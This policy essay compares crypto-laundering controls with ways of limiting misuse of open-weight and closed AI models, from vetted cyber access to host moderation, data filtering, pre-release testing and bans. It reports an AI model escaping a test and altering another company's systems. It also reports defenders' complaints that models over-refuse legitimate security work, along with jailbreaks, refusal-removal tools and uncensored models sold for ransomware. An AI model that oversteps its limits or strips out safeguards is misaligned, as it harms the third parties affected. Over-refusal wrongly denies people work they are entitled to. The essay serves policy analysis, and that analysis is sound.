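Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of the illicit volume, up from 15 percent in 2020, while Bitcoin's share dropped to about 7 percent, according to TodayOnChain. Much of the increase came from A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble, which moved $93 billion according to Kim's *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%* (2026). The last column of the table removes that amount, on the assumption that Chainalysis counted all of it as illicit.

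| Asset | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2025 without A7A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | 15% | 84% | About 60% |
| Bitcoin | About 70% | About 7% | About 18% |
| Others | About 15% | About 9% | About 23% |

The 60 percent figure matches PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*, which gives roughly that share before counting A7A5's effect. It is a better guide to how much illicit money a cooperative issuer could freeze, since A7A5 belongs to a Kremlin-backed network for evading sanctions. Even without A7A5, the stablecoin share has quadrupled since 2020. Criminals want money that holds its value and other people will accept, and many apparently think this is worth the risk of a freeze.

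Criminals also try to reduce the risk of having their funds frozen. TRM Labs found that many fraud networks now move the money they take within 48 hours. They often convert it into assets that are harder to freeze and return to stablecoins only shortly before cashing out. The FATF, which sets international standards against money laundering, warns that a financial conglomerate with links to criminals has developed its own stablecoin to resist freezing and seizure. How well freezing works therefore depends on how quickly the issuer acts, as with an AI company's bans, and on whether criminals still need its token.

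### Why the estimates are uncertain

Analytics companies start with addresses they can connect to a crime through sanctions lists, court cases, police or victims. They look for other addresses that seem to have the same owner, for example because they spend coins in the same transaction, and then add up the payments all of these addresses received. Investigators often identify an address long after the crime, so the totals grow. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Torpey reports in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* that the company later raised its first estimate for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion.

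The totals also depend on what counts as illicit. When a government sanctions a large company, payments to it become illicit even if nobody has changed their behaviour. TRM Labs' total rose from $64.5 billion in 2024 to $158 billion in 2025, and the firm attributes much of the rise to new sanctions and better identification of addresses. It puts A7A5's volume at $72 billion, which is $21 billion less than the Chainalysis figure, even though the token's transfers are public. TRM also estimates that about 34 percent of A7A5's trading was artificial, with the same parties passing tokens back and forth to make the market look busy.

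TRM Labs leaves out the proceeds of crimes committed in ordinary money, such as cash from street drug sales that a dealer later converts to cryptocurrency, and partly for this reason it calls its total a minimum. Both companies sell tracing services, so they benefit if people believe that cryptocurrency crime is widespread and traceable. The appeals court in the Bitcoin Fog case found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link the operator to the mixer, but that finding does not show that worldwide totals are accurate.

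The TRM Labs figure also covers transfers to illicit addresses on only five blockchains, and Monero's is not one of them. So the rise of stablecoins is a shift among assets investigators can trace, and it is little help in estimating how much crime has moved to privacy coins.

### Privacy coins after the delistings

Exchanges cannot check where privacy coins came from, so they have been dropping them. Binance, the largest exchange, removed Monero in February 2024, and Kraken ended trading in it for most European customers later that year. From July 10, 2027, EU law will ban exchanges and other crypto companies from keeping accounts that use such coins to conceal transactions. People will still be able to hold Monero in their own wallets.

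The delistings have not driven Monero out of the drug trade. Nearly half of the 21 darknet markets that opened in 2025 accept only Monero, which TRM Labs links to police pressure on markets that serve Western customers. A dealer who earns Monero must usually swap it for another coin before using a large exchange, and the swap adds a fee and a further risk of fraud. Police have closed some services that make these swaps without asking for identification, including eXch.

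Delistings probably also drive away ordinary holders, who have less reason than illicit users to put up with the inconvenience. The remaining users then have fewer ordinary people to hide among, as EncroChat's customers did. But Monero's ledger hides the amounts, so nobody can measure any fall in illicit sales the way Brownworth and colleagues measured the use of Tornado Cash.

### China's ban on the gateways

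A regulated gateway works only while people need to use it. China has treated all cryptocurrency transactions as illegal since September 2021, so it has no licensed exchanges to check payments. Chainalysis estimates that people there still moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins between July 2025 and June 2026, using wallets they controlled themselves (International Business Times, *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms*, 2026). In Hong Kong, which licenses crypto companies, the money went through those companies instead.

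The number of wallets sending stablecoins directly to other people grew 43-fold between early 2024 and mid-2026, years after the ban began, so something besides the ban must have set off the growth. But because of the ban, no regulated Chinese company could inspect these payments.

The wallets held about $3.1 billion on average, so each dollar changed hands roughly 34 times in the year, which means people were using stablecoins as money. If a factory accepts stablecoins from a customer and uses them to pay its own supplier, neither payment has to go through an exchange. FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* treats such direct payments as a vulnerability because they involve no regulated intermediary. As people become able to buy more goods with stablecoins, criminals will need to cash out less often.

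### The missing cash-out step in AI

Someone who runs an uncensored model on a laptop can use its output without going through a regulated AI company, which is the kind of position launderers would like to be in. If the model writes a phishing email, the email is ready to send, so ChatGPT's operator has no chance to refuse it or ask where it came from.

The crime itself may still involve a gateway. A fraudster who writes emails with a private model has to collect the victims' money, and a bank or exchange can stop the payment without knowing which model wrote the emails. But this protection is independent of monitored AI services, and it doesn't apply to crimes that require no payment, such as making sexual images of a classmate or sabotaging a former employer's computers.

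Restrictions would probably reduce the use of downloaded uncensored models by less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash, which lost most of its traffic although its software still worked. Closing a popular download page would inconvenience casual users, as the loss of the Tornado Cash websites did. But exchanges could also refuse coins that had passed through Tornado Cash, and using a downloaded model involves no similar later step.

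Some companies around the fringe do resemble exchanges in certain ways.

| Gateway | When someone needs it | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Each time they turn coins into ordinary money | The customer's identity and the coins' public history |
| Model host | Once for each model they download | The file, and sometimes the downloader's account |
| Rented computing | Each time they run a model too large for their own machine | Payment details and the amount of computing used |
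| Payment company for an uncensored service | Each time a customer pays | The seller's identity and line of business |

Model hosts such as Hugging Face are the weakest substitute for a cryptocurrency exchange. They resemble one only at the point where a customer first buys coins, and they cannot freeze a file that someone has already downloaded.

Rented computing is the closest equivalent to a cryptocurrency exchange. People who rent hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3 have to keep returning to a company that could verify their identity and close their account. But the company has no equivalent of cryptocurrency's public ledger. It can see that a customer used eight graphics cards for six hours, but without inspecting the customer's files it cannot tell whether they ran an uncensored derivative or a weather simulation. The need to rent also shrinks as smaller models improve, just as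 the need for exchanges shrinks when more shops accept stablecoins.

Payment companies have more influence over sellers than over users. The operators of a service like Kriminal want to spend what they earn, so they face the same cash-out problem as other criminals, but their sums may be too small to attract attention. If all 2,300 users that Kriminal claimed had paid its lowest monthly price, it would have earned about $30,000 a month. Payment companies can put more pressure on openly run businesses, as they did before the image-sharing site banned models of real people. The users who then moved those models to Hugging Face gave them away, so payment companies had no sales to block.

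## What each policy does to both tiers

Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without going through a regulated service, so most policies act before the download. They change how closed services treat their users, what hosting sites carry or what developers may publish. Another approach is to repair the systems that attackers target instead of regulating AI models.

### Stricter safeguards and vetted access

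AI companies have tightened their safeguards against hacking partly under government pressure. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline followed reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. By October, Anthropic's generally available models blocked most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

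David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, thinks American companies gain nothing by restricting tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. For attackers, this assumes that everyone an American company blocks will switch to a Chinese model and lose nothing by it. His argument is stronger for defenders, since Hugging Face lost time to refusals during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack cannot work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account. Delangue's business depends on open models, but other defenders have made the same complaint.

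Vetted access is the companies' answer to that complaint. A company checks who a defender is and what work they do, then relaxes its filters for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
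| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level. It warns that approved users may still have some requests refused.

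If the programme works, fewer defenders will switch to open-weight models and improve tools that misusers can also use. In the earlier example where 60 percent of blocked misusers moved to the fringe, total harm rose by about 2 incidents a year. About 1.6 of those came from hampered defenders and from the improvements that legitimate users brought to the fringe. Vetted access that kept every legitimate user on closed services would therefore reduce the increase to about 0.4. The remaining harm comes from the misusers who leave, and vetted access does nothing about them.

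Some defenders will still leave monitored services. Hugging Face analysed its break-in within hours, so even a two-day wait would be too long for a company that applied only after an attack began. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which may put off a security team whose records contain passwords.

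Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves, because whoever takes one over faces weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, that key would have stopped working within a week, though the criminals could have looked for another.

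Another way to help defenders is to give them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. But a list of flaws also helps an attacker if the code belongs to someone else, so the product's safety depends on how well it checks who owns the code.

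OpenAI has a similar system. In August it offered two levels of vetted access, called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it also trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test. This reduces accidents but offers little protection against a thief, who could set the limits himself.

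Anthropic considered releasing Mythos-class hacking abilities to everyone but said it needed much better safeguards first. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer has safeguards that are both strong and precise enough. Anthropic instead expanded its restricted-access programme from about 50 organisations to about 200 (Tolomia 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Saxe would widen access much further and rely on monitoring. A company that admits more people drives away fewer defenders but has more accounts to watch.

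### Moderation by model hosts

Hugging Face could make uncensored models harder to find without a new law. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the rules kept by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the company forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company says clear violations are subject to immediate action.

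The difficulty is deciding what someone designed a model to do. An altered model that will write ransomware on request will also write a murder scene for a novelist. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call this one of the trickiest problems any platform has faced, because a model can contain objectionable content and also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but most of the harm from a model depends on what people later ask it to do.

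Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into an "answering machine" and nothing more. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). The evidence only partly supports that claim. Lin and colleagues judged few applications to be malicious, but many of the uses researchers have found are chat and role-play rather than research.

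Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks Hugging Face should reconsider hosting unrestricted models for everyone, though he accepts that defenders can use them to investigate flaws. He says determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but he considers mass distribution of the result a separate problem. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways of customising models that leave some safeguards in place.

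Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. The GLM-5.3 derivative it removed in October had a name that advertised offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 model, which the uploader said refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A different uploader described a model as built for offensive hacking and claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. If the company mainly acts on names, an uploader can avoid removal by renaming the model.

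Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, demonstrations that run in a visitor's browser with no installation. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an examination of image-editing Spaces by AI Forensics, a European watchdog. Seven of the nine most popular tools would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3 percent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a sample larger than nine. Hugging Face provides the service here as well as the file, so it could filter requests much as OpenAI does. Moderating Spaces would stop people who cannot or will not install a model, without requiring anyone to decide whether uncensored models should exist.

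Lawmakers have begun with tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. In June, neither Britain nor the United States had an explicit ban in force on distributing them, though Britain had passed one, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Hugging Face's policy already forbade such images, but Transformer found tools for making them on the site after earlier removals.

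Moderation by hosts is unlikely to increase harm. A person who finds the same file on another site is about as dangerous as before, so the break-even share is close to 100 percent. Suppose Hugging Face removed a model that 200 misusers would otherwise download, each causing 0.05 incidents a year. If 90 percent found a copy elsewhere, incidents would fall from 10 a year to 9. Harm would rise only if the new source made people more dangerous, for instance by also offering stolen passwords and advice from other criminals.

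If Hugging Face restricted uncensored models, some casual misusers might go back to monitored services, which could refuse their requests. Novelists and researchers would face the same refusals. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, so it may soon decide how far the restrictions go. It has campaigned for open models and profits when people run models on their own hardware.

### Safeguards built in before release

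A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model, so that a misuser gains less by removing its refusals. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then decided which to remove.

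The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after the main training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

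A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering may therefore hinder an expert who has the right papers less than a novice who does not know what to look for. The experiment also tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not whether anyone could make one. The models were small, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues do not know whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

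Results elsewhere are mixed. In one attempt, OpenAI researchers applied filtering to gpt-oss, and it was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics. It does not make a model's refusals harder to remove. They also list unanswered questions, such as how to filter text in hundreds of languages and whether a model could work out something dangerous from harmless documents.

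Hacking is a hard case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test. By November 11, a week after Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face. If the filtering worked, that version will comply with requests to write exploits but write them badly.

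Developers can combine filtering with training that makes a model harder to alter, but they cannot yet rely on such training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built TamperBench, which simulates different attacks on a model's safeguards, and concluded that today's defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*).

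Filtering makes the fringe less dangerous, which also makes it safer to tighten the rules on closed services. If filtering cut the harm per misuser in the fringe from 0.05 to 0.04 incidents, the break-even share would rise from 40 to 50 percent. Misusers who found the open model useless might also try a closed one, whose operator could catch them.

Filtering helps less if people can download even one equally capable unfiltered model, because it would give misusers most of what the filtered models lack. Defenders could use that model too, but only if they were willing and allowed to. In July, Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2's knowledge of attacks. A version without any hacking knowledge might have been no help, even if it refused nothing. Filtering out hacking knowledge would backfire if defenders lost their fallback while attackers kept using an older or foreign model. In biology, filtering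 would do less harm, since few people outside specialised laboratories need the filtered knowledge for their work.

### Testing open models before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the details in August but had not published them by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks to learn which models the scheme covers.

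*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption for open-weight models. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the exemption seems to cover Chinese models as well as American ones. It may matter little for Chinese models, because their developers have few reasons to volunteer for an American security review.

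MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, credits the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He agrees with them that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he does not think this justifies exempting the models from safety tests.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, Meta could skip the review for that version, even though testing before release matters most for a model that can't be withdrawn.

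Such tests can be useful even though users can strip out the safeguards that the government has approved, because a reviewer can strip them out first and test what remains. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues want more research on how to do it realistically. This answers the common objection that the tests are pointless better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through distillation and fine-tuning. The point about distillation is weak, because distillation produces a different model and leaves the original's safeguards intact.

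Testing only closed models could also shorten defenders' head start. Suppose a closed model is ready in January and an open-weight model will match it in June. If a review holds back the closed model until February, most defenders have four months instead of five. The loss is smaller if the government shares the closed model with some defenders during the review, or if the open model's developer was waiting to distil from the closed model, because the review then delays the open model too.

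The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI law. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers of open-weight models can hardly monitor misuse afterwards, it encourages them to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models. Mistral, a French company known for open weights, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

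Özcan and colleagues would go further and let developers publish weights only after showing that a model is safe enough, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model as dangerous as one that another company has withheld. Their proposal would stop this only if countries adopted common standards, because if only European developers followed it, misusers would download models from elsewhere.

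### Bans and foreign supply

A government could also prohibit some open-weight models. In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Anthropic's outputs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said copying that amounted to theft could lead to sanctions. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that such measures would be misdirected. The accusation was about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and Moonshot could have used both to build a closed model.

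Stout also doubts that the government has the power to ban a free file. Putting Moonshot on the main American export blacklist would restrict what American companies could sell to the company, but would not stop anyone from downloading its models. Export rules generally do not cover software that is already public. The emergency powers law behind many sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to hold up better in court.

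The most common practical objection is that a ban would stop only people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that criminals abroad would download them. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He wants to ban models that have failed a safety test, and says people would need either a site like Hugging Face to get them or a cloud company to run them, both of which American law can reach.

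He is right about models as large as Kimi K3, but he overlooks models small enough to run on a laptop, which people can also share with each other. A ban on hosting would therefore be most effective against the large models that well-resourced groups use and least effective against the small ones that suit a lone amateur.

The foreign-supply objection is also stronger for existing models than for future ones, which only a few companies can afford to train. If China restricted new releases, as it was reportedly considering in July, fewer foreign models would be available to weaken the effect of American rules. MacCarthy therefore wants to negotiate. He suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, to give Chinese developers a reason to take part. Stout expects pressure to have the opposite effect. He cites a study of American export controls from 2007, which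 found that they reduced Chinese imports at first but also led affected companies to spend more on research and file more patents.

A ban could reduce misuse and still increase total harm. Suppose it affects 200 misusers in the fringe who together cause 10 incidents a year. If 50 give up and 150 move to closed services, where each causes 0.02 incidents a year, the group's total falls to 3. But if defenders who lose their open-weight models fail to prevent 8 other incidents a year, the total rises to 11. Closed companies would gain customers either way, and Stout warns that a ban would protect them from competition and give them less reason to fix their own security.

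He would rather those companies police their own services. Unlike a regulator, they can see when thousands of new accounts send similar requests through disguised connections. Better enforcement would slow distillation without taking open-weight models away from anyone, though it could drive some resellers' customers to those models.

### Repair and resilience

Fixing a flaw protects its owner whichever model an attacker uses. In the worked example, if better defences halved the harm per misuser in both tiers, the 2,000 misusers who cause 70 incidents a year would cause 35, and the break-even share would stay at 40 percent. A government can therefore invest in defences without knowing how many people switch between tiers.

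AI companies have begun to pay for some of this work. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million it had already given such organisations in cash. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free security scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also acknowledged that Project Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

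Credits pay for the use of Claude, but Glasswing was mainly short of people to confirm flaws and write fixes. The $35 million in credits will help a lot if Claude can take over more of that work. But if maintainers still have to review every change themselves, some of the money would do more good paying salaries. Credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value and introduce more projects to its products.

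In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" and wants to get advanced AI to defenders before strong hacking abilities become widely available. Stout thinks open-weight models have to be part of this. Billions of devices need protection, and few of their owners will pay $200 a month for the best closed models. A small model on each device could check for phishing at little cost. The US defence research agency DARPA took a similar view when it published the automated security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Restrictions on open weights could therefore make this kind of defence more expensive.

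Resilience can also shift harm to other targets. An attacker who finds a bank well protected may try a hospital, so subsidising organisations that could afford to protect themselves may leave the weakest ones facing more attacks. Resilience is much less useful against some crimes. Software patches can't stop a teenager's classmate from using an image model to make abusive images from her photograph. In such cases, it matters more to remove the images quickly, punish the person who made them and limit the apps that make this easy.

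### Effects on both tiers

| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on the other tier | When it would backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards on closed services | Mainstream | Drives some misusers and defenders to open-weight models | More misusers move to the fringe than the break-even share |
| Vetted access | Mainstream | Gives defenders less reason to improve tools that the fringe can use | Thieves take over vetted accounts and do more harm than the added defenders prevent |
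| Moderation by model hosts | Fringe | Sends some casual users back to monitored services | Users move to sites that make them more dangerous |
| Filtering of training data | Fringe | Makes it safer to tighten mainstream rules | Defenders lose knowledge that attackers can get from another model |
| Tests before release | Closed models only, or both kinds | Can shorten defenders' head start if only closed models have to wait | Companies publish weights to avoid the tests |
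| Bans on open-weight models | Fringe | Moves lawful users and some misusers to closed services | Defenders obey while attackers keep their copies |
| Repair and resilience | The targets of attacks | Reduces harm from both tiers | Attackers learn of flaws from published fixes before users install them |
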